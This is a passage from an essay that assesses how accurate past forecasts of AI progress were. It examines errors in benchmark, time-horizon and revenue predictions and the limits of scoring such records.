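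A newer starting figure would have removed about two fifths of the errors on Cybench and revenue, and most of the error on time horizons. Epoch AI thinks the old starting figure explains less of the revenue error than this. It mainly blames unexpectedly fast growth, because many respondents who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold.

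Starting from an old score can also make a forecast too high. SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the survey for which people's forecasts were too high. o3 had reportedly scored 71.7% on it, but that was for the best of five attempts. Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count that score because the survey question was about single attempts. *AI 2027* started from about the same figure, and its forecast was also too high.

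The time-horizon forecasts closely fit a return to an older trend. The experts predicted growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR reported for 2019 to early 2025. If they had used METR's 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024, they would have predicted about 11 hours. Todd admits to something similar, often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace of 2024 would last.

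Applying both corrections would have made the forecast too high, because the newer starting point already included some of the recent speed-up. An expert who started from 3.1 hours in May and assumed an 89-day doubling time would have predicted about 20 hours, more than twice the November figure.

Another mistake was to judge by how hard a task seemed instead of by the trend. Some people who gave low forecasts for Cybench wrote that the tasks were very difficult, without explaining how that led to their number. On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents argued that using a computer requires good vision, which language models lacked, but a model can do many of the tasks with written commands, without looking at the screen. Todd made the same mistake when he expected new mathematics to need a different kind of insight, as did people who believed that models couldn't help non-experts with biological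 weapons. People also overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish a high score on a test of hacking.

Inside information should help, and the DeepMind remark about the Millennium problem suggests that it does. On the revenue question, though, the useful information was public. AI Digest told respondents that OpenAI had projected $11.6 billion of revenue for the whole of 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $3.6 billion in August 2024. If that grew at a steady percentage rate, it would have to reach about $20 billion by the end of 2025 for the year's revenue to total $11.6 billion, and it did reach about $20 billion. The projection therefore pointed to more revenue from OpenAI alone than the median respondent expected from all three companies together. Respondents may have distrusted the projection, or read the $11.6 billion as a figure for the end of the year.

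### How much the record proves

These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Models tend to improve on all five of AI Digest's benchmarks at once, so someone who correctly guesses the overall pace will do well on most of them. The 684 ranges people gave for benchmark scores were all forecasts of the same five numbers. Todd's formal record is also short, with three results inside the predicted range and two far above it.

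All the results also come from one period of fast progress, which favours forecasters who tend to give high numbers. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of their questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI. Forecasters were therefore already underestimating AI before progress sped up in 2024. But nobody has tested these groups during a slowdown, when their lower forecasts might be more accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and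 2023.

People also choose which forecasts to score. AI Digest fixed its questions before the year began and published all the results, so its survey is the most trustworthy evidence here. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme. Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own forecasts and were open about their mistakes, but self-grading leaves room for generous interpretation.

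The date of scoring also matters, because a forecast scored before its deadline can be proved too low but not yet too high. When Todd wrote in October 2026 about forecasts for the end of the year, the FrontierMath score had already passed the predicted 32%, while higher forecasts still had two months to be reached. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high. Company leaders' predictions that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029 are also still open, and they matter far more to the leaders' record than anything they said about 2025.
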